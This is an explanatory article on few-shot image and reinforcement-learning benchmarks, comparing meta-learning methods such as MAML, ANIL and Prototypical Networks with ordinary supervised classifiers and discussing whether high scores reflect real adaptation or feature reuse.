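# Few-shot and meta-learning benchmarks that need little adaptation

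## What few-shot benchmarks measure and what counts as adaptation

Few-shot learning means learning a new task from very little data, often between one and five labelled examples of each class. Meta-learning methods approach this by training a system on many small tasks, with the aim that it will learn further tasks quickly. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have compared these methods on a handful of standard benchmarks, some in image classification and some in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A high score is usually taken to mean that the system learns new tasks fast, which is a safe conclusion only if a system that learned little or nothing from the new task would score badly. That depends on what the tasks contain, how the system was trained, and what counts as adaptation.

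### One task from start to finish

In a 5-way 1-shot image task, the system receives five photographs labeled 1 to 5, for example one each of a dog, a cat, a frog, a cupcake and a phone. It has never trained on any of these classes. The five photographs are the support set, the data it may learn from. It then has to assign a label from 1 to 5 to each photograph in the query set, which might contain 15 more photographs of each class, 75 in all. If it gets 45 right, it scores 60%, compared with an average of 20% for random guessing.

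Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, defined the general form of the task as N classes with K labelled examples each, which makes chance accuracy 1/N. A 5-way 5-shot task therefore has 25 support images. Some sets of five classes are much easier than others, so a benchmark score is an average over many random tasks. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, averaged over 600 tasks on one dataset and 1,000 on another. The 95% confidence interval reported with such an average reflects variation among the sampled tasks, but not variation between training runs.

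Meta-training usually takes the same form. Vinyals and colleagues argued that training conditions should match test conditions, so they also split the training data into small tasks, which they called episodes, each with its own support and query set.

The numbering of the classes is arbitrary and changes from task to task. In an example from *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019), frog is output 3 in one task and output 2 in a second, whose classes are airplane, frog, boat, car and pumpkin. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how random relabelling during training keeps a network from learning a fixed link between a category and a label. The shuffling makes the tasks mutually exclusive, meaning that no single fixed function can solve them all, so a system cannot ignore the support set. It may still need very little from the support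 set, perhaps only which number each class has in the current task.

### Three image datasets

Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn once by 20 different people. Its creators' original split, described in *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), is by alphabet. A system trains on 964 characters from 30 alphabets, and in each test task it must tell apart 20 characters from one alphabet it has not seen. Most meta-learning papers use another version. For example, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) uses 1,200 randomly chosen characters for training, regardless of alphabet, and the other 423 for testing. It also counts rotations by multiples of 90 degrees as new characters, which brings the training classes to 4,800. In this version, the characters within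 a task mostly come from different alphabets and look less alike, and Lake and his co-authors consider it the easier problem.

Vinyals and colleagues made miniImageNet as a small alternative to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has 100 classes, each with 600 colour images of 84 × 84 pixels. They trained on 80 classes and tested on 20. Sachin Ravi and Hugo Larochelle later chose a different set of 100 classes and used 64 for training, 16 for validation (choosing settings during development) and 20 for testing, which became the usual split. Finn and colleagues report this split as 64, 12 and 24, most likely by mistake, since they credit Ravi and Larochelle for it.

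Both datasets test models on new classes but never on a new kind of picture, and in the standard protocol every task has the same number of classes and the same number of examples per class. Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) raised both complaints in *Meta-Dataset* and built a larger benchmark from ten existing datasets: ImageNet, Omniglot, aircraft, birds, textures, Quick Draw sketches, fungi, flowers, traffic signs and the everyday objects of MSCOCO. Eight of these have their classes split between training, validation and testing, at roughly 70, 15 and 15%. Traffic signs and MSCOCO appear only in testing. The ImageNet split follows the hierarchy of concepts, so all 130 test classes are devices, all 158 validation classes are carnivores, and the remaining 712 classes are used for training.

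Each Meta-Dataset task draws its classes, often between 5 and 50, from a single source dataset, with unequal numbers of examples per class. A support set can hold up to 500 images, which is a lot for a few-shot task. Later work added three older image datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, bringing the total to thirteen. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) trains on eight of these and holds out the other five as unseen domains.

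### Prototypical Networks and MAML

The body of an image network is every layer except the last, and it turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The head is the last layer, and it turns those features into a score for each class.

Prototypical Networks, the method of Snell and colleagues, learn only a body, $f_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its weights. Given a task, the method first averages the features of the support images $S_k$ of each class $k$:

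$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in S_k} f_\phi(x_i)$$

It then gives a query image $x$ to the class with the nearest average. To get a probability that training can improve, it turns the distances $d$ into

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-d(f_\phi(x),c_k))}{\sum_{k'}\exp(-d(f_\phi(x),c_{k'}))}$$

In the 1-shot task above, the "average" for frogs is the features of the one frog. Meta-training updates $\phi$ using the error on the query images. At meta-testing, $\phi$ is fixed and only the five averages are new. Snell and colleagues also show that, with squared Euclidean distance, the rule is equivalent to a linear layer with weights $2c_k$ and offsets $-\lVert c_k\rVert^2$, so computing the class averages amounts to creating a new head in one step.

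Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Finn and colleagues introduced, keeps an ordinary network with a head and looks for a good starting point for all its weights $\theta$. It has two loops. In the inner loop, the network takes one or a few steps of gradient descent on the support loss of task $i$, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_i' = \theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta)$$

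The outer loop scores the adapted weights on the query set, adds up the losses over a batch of tasks, and moves the starting point so that the next round of adaptation will end better:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta_i')$$

The inner loop updates a temporary copy of all the weights, both body and head, which is discarded at the end of each task. Only the outer loop changes $\theta$. Meta-testing has no outer loop, so the inner loop starts from the same $\theta$ for each new task and trains on that task's support set. For miniImageNet, Finn and colleagues used five inner steps during training and ten at test time, with 15 query images per class for the outer loss. Full MAML requires second derivatives because the outer gradient passes through the inner update. A first-order version omits them to reduce computation.

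### The one term that differs

The plain alternative is to train a single set of weights to do well on average over all training tasks. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, write this multi-task objective next to MAML's. Leaving aside the division into support and query data, and writing $T$ for the number of tasks, the pair is

$$\text{multi-task:}\quad \min_\theta \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} L_i(\theta)$$

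$$\text{MAML:}\quad \min_\theta \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} L_i\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

The objectives differ only in the term $-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)$, so they coincide when $\alpha$ is zero. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) draws the same contrast, describing multi-task learning as single-level optimisation with no meta-objective above it.

A toy version of the two-task case that Collins and colleagues analyse illustrates the effect of the extra term. The model has a single weight, $\theta$. Task A has the loss $0.1\,\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and task B has the loss $0.5\,(\theta-1)^2$, which is five times as steep and lowest at 1. The multi-task objective is minimised at $\theta\approx0.83$, close to B's minimum, because the same error adds more loss on B. With one inner step at $\alpha=1$, task B reaches its minimum from any starting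 point, while task A covers only a fifth of the distance to its own. MAML therefore starts at 0, the minimum for A, and the inner step moves the weight to 1 for B. If the two losses were equally steep and the step were smaller, both objectives would be minimised at 0.5. The extra term can therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on the tasks.

MAML's starting point in this example fits task B badly until the inner step corrects it. *Meta-Q-Learning* (Fakoor, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point with a first-order expansion. For small $\alpha$, and with the same data in both loops, $L(\theta-\alpha\nabla L(\theta))\approx L(\theta)-\alpha\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2$. For a given loss, the objective is therefore lower where the gradient is larger, which is where the model under-fits the individual tasks.

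In multi-task training, the same input may require different outputs in different tasks. Finn and colleagues point out that a network that cannot distinguish the tasks then learns the average answer. In image classification, researchers commonly avoid this by training one ordinary classifier over all the training classes at once and keeping its body. In reinforcement learning, they commonly give the policy a summary of what has happened so far.

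### Tasks whose identity is hidden

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) illustrates this with a racing game. The state includes the view of the track and the car's speed, the actions are steering, setting the speed and braking, and the reward is 1 at the finish and 0 everywhere else.

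A few-shot benchmark requires a distribution of such problems, usually with the same states and actions but different rewards or physics. Finn and colleagues used a simulated two-dimensional cheetah. In one set of tasks it must run either forward or backward, and in another it must hold a target speed between 0 and 2. The policy's input never includes the direction or speed that the current task rewards. A few trial runs serve as the support set, with 20 runs of 200 time steps for each gradient step in the cheetah tasks. Fresh runs with the adapted policy serve as the query set, and the score is their average total reward.

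The agent has to identify the task from experience, and sometimes that is quick. In one problem, the agent is a point on a plane that must reach a goal somewhere in a unit square. It observes only its own position, and its reward is minus the squared distance to the goal. Three rewards, from three positions that do not lie on a line, determine the goal exactly. A policy that can already move to any given spot needs to learn nothing further. Working out which task one faces and applying existing behaviour is called task inference.

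Fakoor and colleagues treat the task's identity as a hidden variable and give the policy a context variable to represent it. A recurrent network processes the states, actions and rewards so far, and the internal state it carries from step to step becomes an extra input to the policy. The weights stay fixed during the task, but the policy's behaviour may change completely. PEARL, which infers a context from a window of recent experience, and recurrent policies in general use the same idea. Hoppmann and Scholz call such methods memory-based, in contrast to gradient-based methods like MAML.

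### Kinds of adaptation

"Adaptation" can thus mean several things, which the table sorts by how much of the system the new task's data can alter.

| Kind | What the new data change | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Everything | A policy that acts on the current state alone |
| Updated memory | A context variable or internal state | All weights | A recurrent policy |
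| New head or class averages | The last layer, or one stored average per class | The body | Prototypical Networks |
| New weights throughout | Body and head | Only the shared starting point | MAML, or fine-tuning a whole pretrained network |

The table shows what can change. In practice, a method in the bottom row may barely change the weights of its body, so we have to measure them to know how much they change.

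Raghu and colleagues define two reduced forms of MAML that belong in the third row. ANIL (Almost No Inner Loop) runs the inner loop only on the head, in both training and testing. NIL (No Inner Loop) drops the head after training and labels each query image by comparing its features with those of the support images. The name NIL can mislead, because the method takes no gradient steps on a new task but still needs the labelled support images to classify anything. The same holds for Matching Networks, from Vinyals and colleagues, which weights the support labels by how closely each support image resembles the query. It could equally be classed as a memory method, since it stores the support set and retrieves labels from it.

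### Three claims that need separate evidence

Criticism of few-shot benchmarks mixes up three claims. The strongest is that a system can do well with no data from the new task. The test is to remove the support set, its labels, or the agent's record of past rewards, and check whether the system still scores well. If class numbers are reshuffled for each task, any system that sees one query image at a time should score at chance without the support labels, because it can't tell from a picture of a frog which number was assigned to frogs.

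The claim that a system can handle a new task without changing its weights is weaker than the claim that it needs no data from that task. The test is to freeze the network after training but still let it use the support set or its memory. Prototypical Networks meet this condition by design. A frozen network may still depend on the support set, so a good score is poor evidence that the support set is unnecessary.

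The claim that a system needs no training for adaptation concerns what happens before the new task arrives. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats the training algorithm and the adaptation algorithm as separate choices. To test the claim, researchers can replace meta-training with ordinary supervised training, keep the same procedure on new tasks (nearest class average, a fresh linear head, or fine-tuning of every weight), and compare the results. Collins and colleagues likewise give the multi-task solution its own gradient step on each new task before scoring it. An ordinary classifier can therefore support the claim that meta-training is unnecessary even if all its weights change at test time. Freezing a MAML network at test time does not support that claim, because its features still come from an outer loop that optimized performance after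 adaptation.

The distinction between multi-task training and meta-training is less clear for policies with memory. The multi-task objective contains no term for quick adaptation, but if a policy can remember its rewards, training it for a high average over many hidden tasks partly rewards identifying each task early. Fakoor and colleagues describe a policy with a context variable, trained on average reward, as having no meta-training, but they also call the multi-task objective "the simplest form of meta-training".

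## Freezing a meta-learned network on Omniglot and miniImageNet

MAML can change every weight of a network for each new task. Raghu and colleagues asked how much it actually changes them. If MAML works by *rapid learning*, meta-training finds a starting point from which a few gradient steps make large, useful changes to the network's features. If it works by *feature reuse*, the features at the starting point already suit new tasks, and the inner loop barely changes them.

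The head has to change in either case because the class numbering changes from task to task, so the dispute is about the body. The body in these experiments is small, with four convolutional layers that have 32 filters each on miniImageNet.

### Freezing layers at test time

Raghu and colleagues trained networks with ordinary MAML, then stopped the inner loop from changing some layers at test time. They froze the layer nearest the image first and added the others one by one. If the network relied on rapid learning in its body, accuracy should fall sharply. The table gives 5-way accuracy on miniImageNet in percent, averaged over three training runs.

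| Frozen layers | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| 1 | 46.5 | 63.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 46.4 | 62.6 |
| 1 to 3 | 46.3 | 61.2 |
| 1 to 4 (whole body) | 46.3 | 61.0 |

Freezing the whole body lowers accuracy by 0.6 points with one example per class and 2.1 points with five. Guessing would score 20%, so in the 5-shot setting the frozen network scores 41 points above chance, compared with 43 for the fully adapting network. The 5-shot drop is larger than the variation between runs, so changing the body probably helps a little when there are 25 images to learn from. Freezing had a similarly small effect on networks that were only a third of the way through training.

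### Comparing features before and after adaptation

The same group also used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to measure how much the inner loop changes what each layer computes. CCA passes the same images through a layer before and after the inner loop, which gives each neuron in both versions a list of outputs, one per image. It then finds a weighted mix of neurons in each version so that the outputs of the two mixes correlate as strongly as possible. It repeats this for further mixes and averages the correlations into a score between 0 and 1. Because CCA allows any weighted mix, a layer whose neurons are only reordered still scores 1.

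Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares a layer's responses to images before and after adaptation. For each version of the layer, it tabulates how similar the responses to each pair of images are, then measures how well the two tables agree. CKA is high if, for example, a dog and a cat produce similar responses both before and after adaptation, and a phone produces a very different response both times.

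On miniImageNet, every layer of the body had a CCA score above 0.9, while the head scored below 0.5. CKA showed the same pattern. The body's weights also changed little, even though its layers have more weights than the head.

High similarity scores in the early layers are not evidence of anything specific to MAML. In *Exploring the Similarity of Representations in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2021) randomly initialised the network that MAML uses for Omniglot and trained it in the ordinary way to recognise handwritten digits. Its early layers hardly changed either, although a random network has no learned features to reuse. They suspect that early layers receive smaller gradients because they are further from the output.

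Goerttler and Obermayer also found that the inner loop changed the early layers more than thousands of steps of late meta-training did, and that most of this change came in the first inner step. They conclude that some rapid learning happens even in the early layers. But the comparison with late meta-training is weak evidence, because performance has nearly levelled off by then. The freezing test is the main evidence for feature reuse because it directly measures whether a change matters for accuracy, which a similarity score does not.

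### Dropping the inner loop, then the head

If the body barely needs the inner loop at test time, it may not need it in training either. That is the idea behind ANIL, which adapts only the head in both phases, while the outer loop still trains the whole network. NIL takes a network trained with ANIL, drops the head, and weights each support label by the cosine similarity between that image's features and the query's. Raghu and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

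| Method | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 93.7 | 96.4 | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| ANIL | 96.2 | 98.0 | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| NIL | 96.7 | 98.0 | 48.0 | 62.2 |

The simpler methods do better on Omniglot and slightly worse on 5-shot miniImageNet. ANIL also learns features very similar to MAML's. The average CCA score between a MAML body and an ANIL body was 0.50, compared with 0.51 between two MAML bodies from different random starts. ANIL is also faster, at about 1.7 times the speed of MAML per training step and 4.1 times at test time.

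In *BOIL*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) retrained MAML with 64 filters per layer and tested it on 5-shot miniImageNet. The network scored 20.0%, which is chance, before the inner step and 61.8% after it. When they discarded the head and compared features with class averages, it scored 64.6% before the inner step and 64.5% after it. All the useful adaptation was in the head, and simple averaging was slightly more accurate than gradient descent.

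NIL's scores show that a network can handle these tasks with fixed weights, but not that it can do so without data from them, because NIL still uses the support labels.

Raghu and colleagues extend their conclusion to methods that never take gradient steps on a new task. Some of these methods encode the support set jointly, so that each image's features depend on the others, which they count as rapid learning. They count encoding each image separately and comparing by cosine similarity as feature reuse. They note that Matching Networks score 44.2% on 1-shot miniImageNet with joint encoding and 41.2% without it, and they call the difference small. Three points is a fair share of the 24 points that the better version gains over chance, but most of the performance remains without joint encoding.

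The reinforcement learning evidence is thinner. On HalfCheetah-Direction, the forward/backward task, ANIL reached an average return of 363 and MAML 170. On the version with a target speed, the returns were −121 and −139, and on point navigation −20.1 and −20.3 (higher is better in all three). The large gap on the direction task is weak evidence that ANIL is the better method, because each figure averages three training runs and Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that their MAML scores do not match the original ones, perhaps because results vary widely with the random start. MAML originally reached about 293 on the direction task after one gradient step.

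In image classification, the head mostly matches features to class numbers, but in a policy it turns 100 features into movements, so changing the head alone may be enough to turn a forward run into a backward one. ANIL's scores suggest that the body's features can serve both behaviours, so the agent's behaviour may change a great deal even when the body is fixed.

### Which kind of training produces the features

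Raghu and colleagues trained the same body in six ways to find out which training produces good features at test time. They scored each version on miniImageNet with NIL's cosine comparison. The results are again in percent.

| Training of the body | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4 | 61.5 |
| ANIL | 48.0 | 62.2 |
| One ordinary classifier over all training classes | 39.7 | 54.4 |
| NIL's cosine comparison used in training too | 38.3 | 43.0 |
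| None (random weights) | 32.9 | 43.2 |
| Multi-task training with one shared head | 26.5 | 34.2 |

The multi-task network did worse than a network with no training at all. It saw the same small tasks as MAML, but it had a single head with five outputs and no inner loop. With the class numbers reshuffled, the same picture came with different labels, and the network had no way to tell which task it was in. If all five numbers are equally likely, the expected loss for the picture is

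$$-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\log p_j(x)$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to output $j$. This is lowest when every $p_j$ is 1/5, whatever the picture shows. Training thus rewards the network for giving the same answer to frogs and phones, and it can wipe out differences between images that even random features preserve.

Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, found the same failure in a larger, 18-layer network trained on miniImageNet tasks with zero inner steps. The network stayed near chance, and its features were again worse than random ones. The same procedure did reach a low training loss on a synthetic regression problem, which has no class numbers to shuffle.

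Even when Raghu and colleagues froze the shared-head network's body and trained a new head on it with MAML, the network still scored 26.5% in the 1-shot setting. Its features are poor, so training on many tasks at once does not by itself explain MAML's success.

Multi-task training without this handicap is a different matter. Wang, Zhao and Li (2021), in *Bridging Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning*, gave every training task a head of its own. With $f_\phi$ for the body and $w_i$ for the head of task $i$, their objective is

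$$\min_{\phi,\,w_1,\dots,w_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\phi(X_i)\,w_i,\;Y_i\big)$$

where $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the images and labels of task $i$ and $\ell$ is the loss. ANIL minimises nearly the same sum, except that it computes each $w_i$ afresh in the inner loop instead of storing it. Wang and colleagues prove that very wide networks trained in the two ways make similar predictions on new tasks, with a gap that shrinks as the networks get deeper. In their image experiments, the multi-task network kept its body, received a new head for each test task, and performed about as well as a leading meta-learning method that trained roughly ten times more slowly. The 26.5% result therefore counts against multi-task training with one head and shuffled labels, but not against multi-task training in general.

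Collins, Mokhtari and colleagues (2022), in *MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations*, explain in a simpler setting why separate heads matter. Each task is a linear regression problem, and its true solution is $B_*w_i^*$, where the matrix $B_*$ holds $k$ features that all tasks share and $w_i^*$ says how task $i$ combines them. The network has a body $B$ and a head $w$. With unlimited data, plain training on the average loss over $n$ tasks updates the body by

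$$B\leftarrow B\,(I-\beta ww^\top)+\beta B_*\bar w^*w^\top$$

where $\bar w^*$ is the average of the true heads. The part containing $B_*$ has rank one, so a step can improve the body in only one direction. In first-order ANIL, each task has an adapted head $w_i$, and the update becomes

$$B\leftarrow B\Big(I-\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i w_iw_i^\top\Big)+B_*\,\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i w_i^*w_i^\top$$

Suppose there are two shared features and four tasks with true heads (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The heads average to zero, so plain training gets no signal about $B_*$. If each head has first adapted towards its own task, the products $w_i^*w_i^\top$ do not cancel, and the body improves in both directions. Collins and colleagues prove that ANIL and MAML recover the shared features exponentially fast if the tasks are diverse enough. In simulation, plain training failed to recover them. MAML needs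 a better starting point than ANIL because changing the body in the inner loop can interfere. The proof covers only linear networks, but it shows how adaptation can be essential during training even if the trained body needs no adaptation.

MAML scored 48.4% and the ordinary classifier 39.7%, which still suggests that meta-training helps, at least in a network this small. Supervised pretraining is a stronger rival in larger networks. In *Unraveling Meta-Learning*, Goldblum, Reich and colleagues (2020) found evidence for two mechanisms behind the benefit of meta-training.

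Methods that keep the body fixed in the inner loop pull the features of each class into a tight cluster, so it matters less which example is in the support set. Goldblum and colleagues measured the spread within classes relative to the distance between them. For the network of MetaOptNet, a method that solves for the best head in each task, this ratio was 1.29 on miniImageNet after meta-training and 3.13 after ordinary training. The 1-shot accuracies were 62.6% and 56.2%. Adding a penalty for scattered classes to ordinary training raised its accuracy to 59.4%, which closed about half of the gap, so clustering seems to explain part of the advantage but not all of it.

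MAML does not fit this account. Its ratio was 3.94 after 1-shot training, worse than the 3.35 of an ordinary classifier with the same architecture. Yet MAML's features scored better in the cosine comparison, so tight clusters cannot be the reason for that score.

The other mechanism applies to methods that adapt the whole network. Goldblum and colleagues studied Reptile, a relative of MAML that repeatedly moves the starting weights towards the weights it reaches after training on each task. They propose that Reptile finds starting weights close to good solutions for many tasks. When they added a penalty that kept the solutions for different tasks close together, 1-shot accuracy rose from 50.0% to 51.9% and the weights changed less on new tasks. Small weight changes can therefore be part of how a method adapts, but this test was on Reptile, and it is still unknown whether MAML works the same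 way.

### Methods and tasks that make the body change

The test tasks in miniImageNet contain no new kind of picture, which favours reusing features. Oh and colleagues argue that features should change when the new images look different, and they built BOIL (Body Only update in Inner Loop) to force that change. BOIL reverses ANIL by changing the body in the inner loop and keeping the head fixed. The head has one weight vector for each class number, so the network can solve a task only by moving the features of each class towards the vector with the right number.

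They tested it on miniImageNet and on Cars, which contains photographs of different car models. They also trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other. These are the 5-way 5-shot accuracies in percent.

| Method | miniImageNet | Trained on miniImageNet, tested on Cars | Cars | Trained on Cars, tested on miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 61.8 | 44.6 | 53.2 | 30.6 |
| ANIL | 63.0 | 46.6 | 62.0 | 35.4 |
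| BOIL | 66.5 | 50.6 | 75.2 | 44.5 |

BOIL's features change during the inner step. Without its head, it scored 32.0% on miniImageNet before the step and 64.6% after it. The features change mostly in the last convolutional layer, while those in earlier layers stay much the same.

It is less clear whether the features need to change. When trained on miniImageNet and tested without its head, ANIL scores 66.1% on miniImageNet and 49.6% on Cars, which removes most of BOIL's lead on both. Much of the apparent benefit of changing features may therefore arise because fitting a new head with one gradient step lowers ANIL's accuracy. BOIL's leads after training on Cars are much larger and harder to explain this way. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings favor BOIL, but they report that it remains ahead when each method has settings that suit it.

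Their experiments also address two doubts about the original study. On Cars, a MAML body trained on miniImageNet scored 47.7% without its head before the inner step and 47.5% after it, so unfamiliar images alone do not make MAML learn new features. MAML and ANIL also match with a 12-layer network, not just a four-layer one, as both scored 68.5% on 5-shot miniImageNet.

Miranda and colleagues kept MAML as it was and changed the tasks. Each task was to learn a function computed by a small four-layer network with random weights. For every task, they drew new weights for the first three layers from a distribution whose spread they could increase, so that tasks would differ in the features they need and not only in the head. They then measured the change in the body as one minus the CCA score. It was about 0.36 on a set of 200 such functions and 0.44 with an unlimited supply of sine waves, compared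 with 0.1 on miniImageNet. They did not use CKA because, according to earlier work they cite, it can fail to detect the removal of up to 97% of a layer's principal components.

MAML can therefore change its features considerably if its training tasks require it, and the small change on miniImageNet is partly due to the dataset. But these were regression problems without images, and Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no thorough test on real images. They also measured only the size of the change. To show that MAML's performance depended on that change, they would have to freeze the body and find that the error rises.

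Meta Omnium, a benchmark that combines image classification with outlining objects and locating body parts, provides some evidence from real images. It trains MAML on all three kinds of task and uses CCA to compare each layer before and after adaptation. The last layers changed most, as on miniImageNet, but the earlier ones also changed substantially, by an amount that depended on the kind of task. Meta Omnium attributes this to the greater variety of tasks and images. The random head at the start of each test task may also contribute, because the first gradients reach the body through it. MAML still ranked below Prototypical Networks, whose body stays fixed, in the 1-shot tests after training on all three kinds of task. Their average ranks among nine methods were 3.7 and 2.5.

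## Ordinary supervised training against meta-learning on few-shot image classification

When Raghu and colleagues compared six ways of training the same network body, an ordinary classifier scored 39.7% on 1-shot miniImageNet, almost nine points behind MAML. Around the same time, three other groups got much better results from ordinary classifiers. Each group trained a network to tell all the training classes apart at once, using an objective that didn't reward quick adaptation, and then fitted it to each new task with a simple procedure. By 2020, the best of these classifiers outperformed the leading meta-learning methods.

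### How plain classifiers caught up

Published scores were hard to compare in 2019 because every group used its own network and training details. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore reimplemented four meta-learning methods under common conditions in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019) and compared them with two plain classifiers, Baseline and Baseline++. Baseline trains a network on the 64 training classes of miniImageNet, freezes the body, and fits a new linear head to the support set of each task. Baseline++ instead uses a head that scores each class by the cosine similarity between the image's features and a weight vector for that class. Training with this head draws the features of images in the same class closer together.

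These are the 5-way accuracies, in percent, with a four-layer network on miniImageNet and on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Relation Networks are a meta-learning method that learns how to compare images instead of using a fixed distance measure.

| Method | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | Birds, 1-shot | Birds, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.1 | 62.5 | 47.1 | 64.2 |
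| Baseline++ | 48.2 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 79.3 |
| Matching Networks | 48.1 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 75.3 |
| Prototypical Networks | 44.4 | 64.2 | 50.5 | 76.4 |
| MAML | 46.5 | 62.7 | 54.7 | 75.8 |
| Relation Networks | 49.3 | 66.6 | 62.3 | 77.8 |

Baseline++ is within two points of the best score in every column, although it had no meta-training. Baseline does badly on the birds but matches MAML on 5-shot miniImageNet. It had looked weaker in earlier studies, largely because it was trained without data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and colour changes). When Chen and colleagues left augmentation out, Baseline fell from 62.5% to 54.5% on 5-shot miniImageNet. Meta-learning methods were sensitive to training details too. Prototypical Networks gained two to three points on miniImageNet when their training tasks had 20 or 30 classes instead of five.

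The plain classifier did best when the type of image changed between training and testing. Chen and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on miniImageNet and tested them on 5-shot bird tasks. The plain classifier, called Baseline, scored 65.6%, Prototypical Networks 62.0% and MAML 51.3%. Baseline fits its new head for 100 steps, while MAML normally takes only a few, so part of MAML's deficit may come from stopping too early. MAML improved considerably when it also took 100 steps.

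Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, changed every weight for each new task. They first trained a wide 28-layer network on all the training classes, then added a new head for the task. The head's starting weights for each class were the network's average output for that class's support images, scaled to length one. This made the network start as something close to a nearest-average classifier. They then trained it on the support set in the ordinary way, at a low learning rate.

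They also built a version that uses the query images, without their labels. With $S$ for the support set, $Q$ for the query set, and $N_s$ and $N_q$ for their sizes, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}-\log p_\Theta(y\mid x)\;+\;\frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{x\in Q}H\big(p_\Theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for all the weights and $H$ is the entropy of the network's prediction. Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes, so the extra term pushes it towards a confident answer for every query image. This is called transductive fine-tuning, and it beat all earlier methods on four benchmarks with a single set of hyperparameters. The comparison favours it, though. A 1-shot task has five support images and usually 75 query images, and most of the competing methods made no use of the query images before classifying them.

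Dhillon and colleagues presented their method as evidence that the benchmarks and the way people used them had serious limits, and did not recommend it as the right way to do few-shot learning. For example, some groups had trained on the validation classes as well as the training classes, and one had tuned its hyperparameters separately for each kind of task, with values that differed by up to six orders of magnitude.

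In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) got the best results with the simplest method. They merged all the meta-training data into one classification problem, trained a 12-layer residual network (ResNet-12) on it, and froze the layers that produce its features. For each new task, they fitted only a logistic regression to the features of the support images. They then improved the features by self-distillation, in which a new network with the same architecture learns from an equal mix of the true labels and the first network's predicted probabilities.

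Their comparison included tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark with 608 classes, whose test classes come from different broad categories than its training classes. The table gives 5-way accuracies in percent. The fine-tuning row shows the version of Dhillon and colleagues' method that does not use the query images.

| Method | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | tieredImageNet, 1-shot | tieredImageNet, 5-shot |
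|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet (meta-learning) | 62.6 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 81.6 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 57.7 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 85.6 |
| Logistic regression on fixed features | 62.0 | 79.6 | 69.7 | 84.4 |
| The same after self-distillation | 64.8 | 82.1 | 71.5 | 86.0 |

MetaOptNet is the fairest comparison because it uses the same ResNet-12. Without distillation, the plain classifier matches it on miniImageNet and beats it by about three to four points on tieredImageNet, so ordinary training did at least as well as one of the strongest meta-learning methods of the time. Distillation adds another two to three points, but MetaOptNet was trained without it. Tian and colleagues also found that features learned without labels did about as well as those from supervised training.

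Meta-training can still improve a good classifier. *Meta-Baseline* (2020) trains an ordinary classifier and then adds a stage of meta-learning. It reports that this stage improved both 1-shot and 5-shot accuracy on miniImageNet, but only 1-shot accuracy on tieredImageNet and on a version of ImageNet with 800 training classes. The benefit therefore seems largest when the network was trained on few classes and has only one example of each new one.

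### Why the baseline in the freezing study was so weak

The 39.7% is partly due to the small network, since Tian and colleagues scored 62.0% with a much larger one. But network size cannot explain why the ordinary classifier scored lower than MAML, because both used the same network body.

Training details are a more likely cause. In the 5-shot setting, the classifier of Raghu and colleagues scored 54.4%, almost the same as Chen and colleagues got from a four-layer Baseline without data augmentation. The match could be a coincidence, since the networks had different widths and the two groups classified the query images differently. But augmentation raised Baseline's accuracy by eight points, slightly more than the seven-point gap between the ordinary classifier and MAML. Larger networks are also sensitive to training details. On 1-shot miniImageNet, Goldblum and colleagues got 56.2% by training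 MetaOptNet's network in the ordinary way, six points less than Tian and colleagues got from the same architecture.

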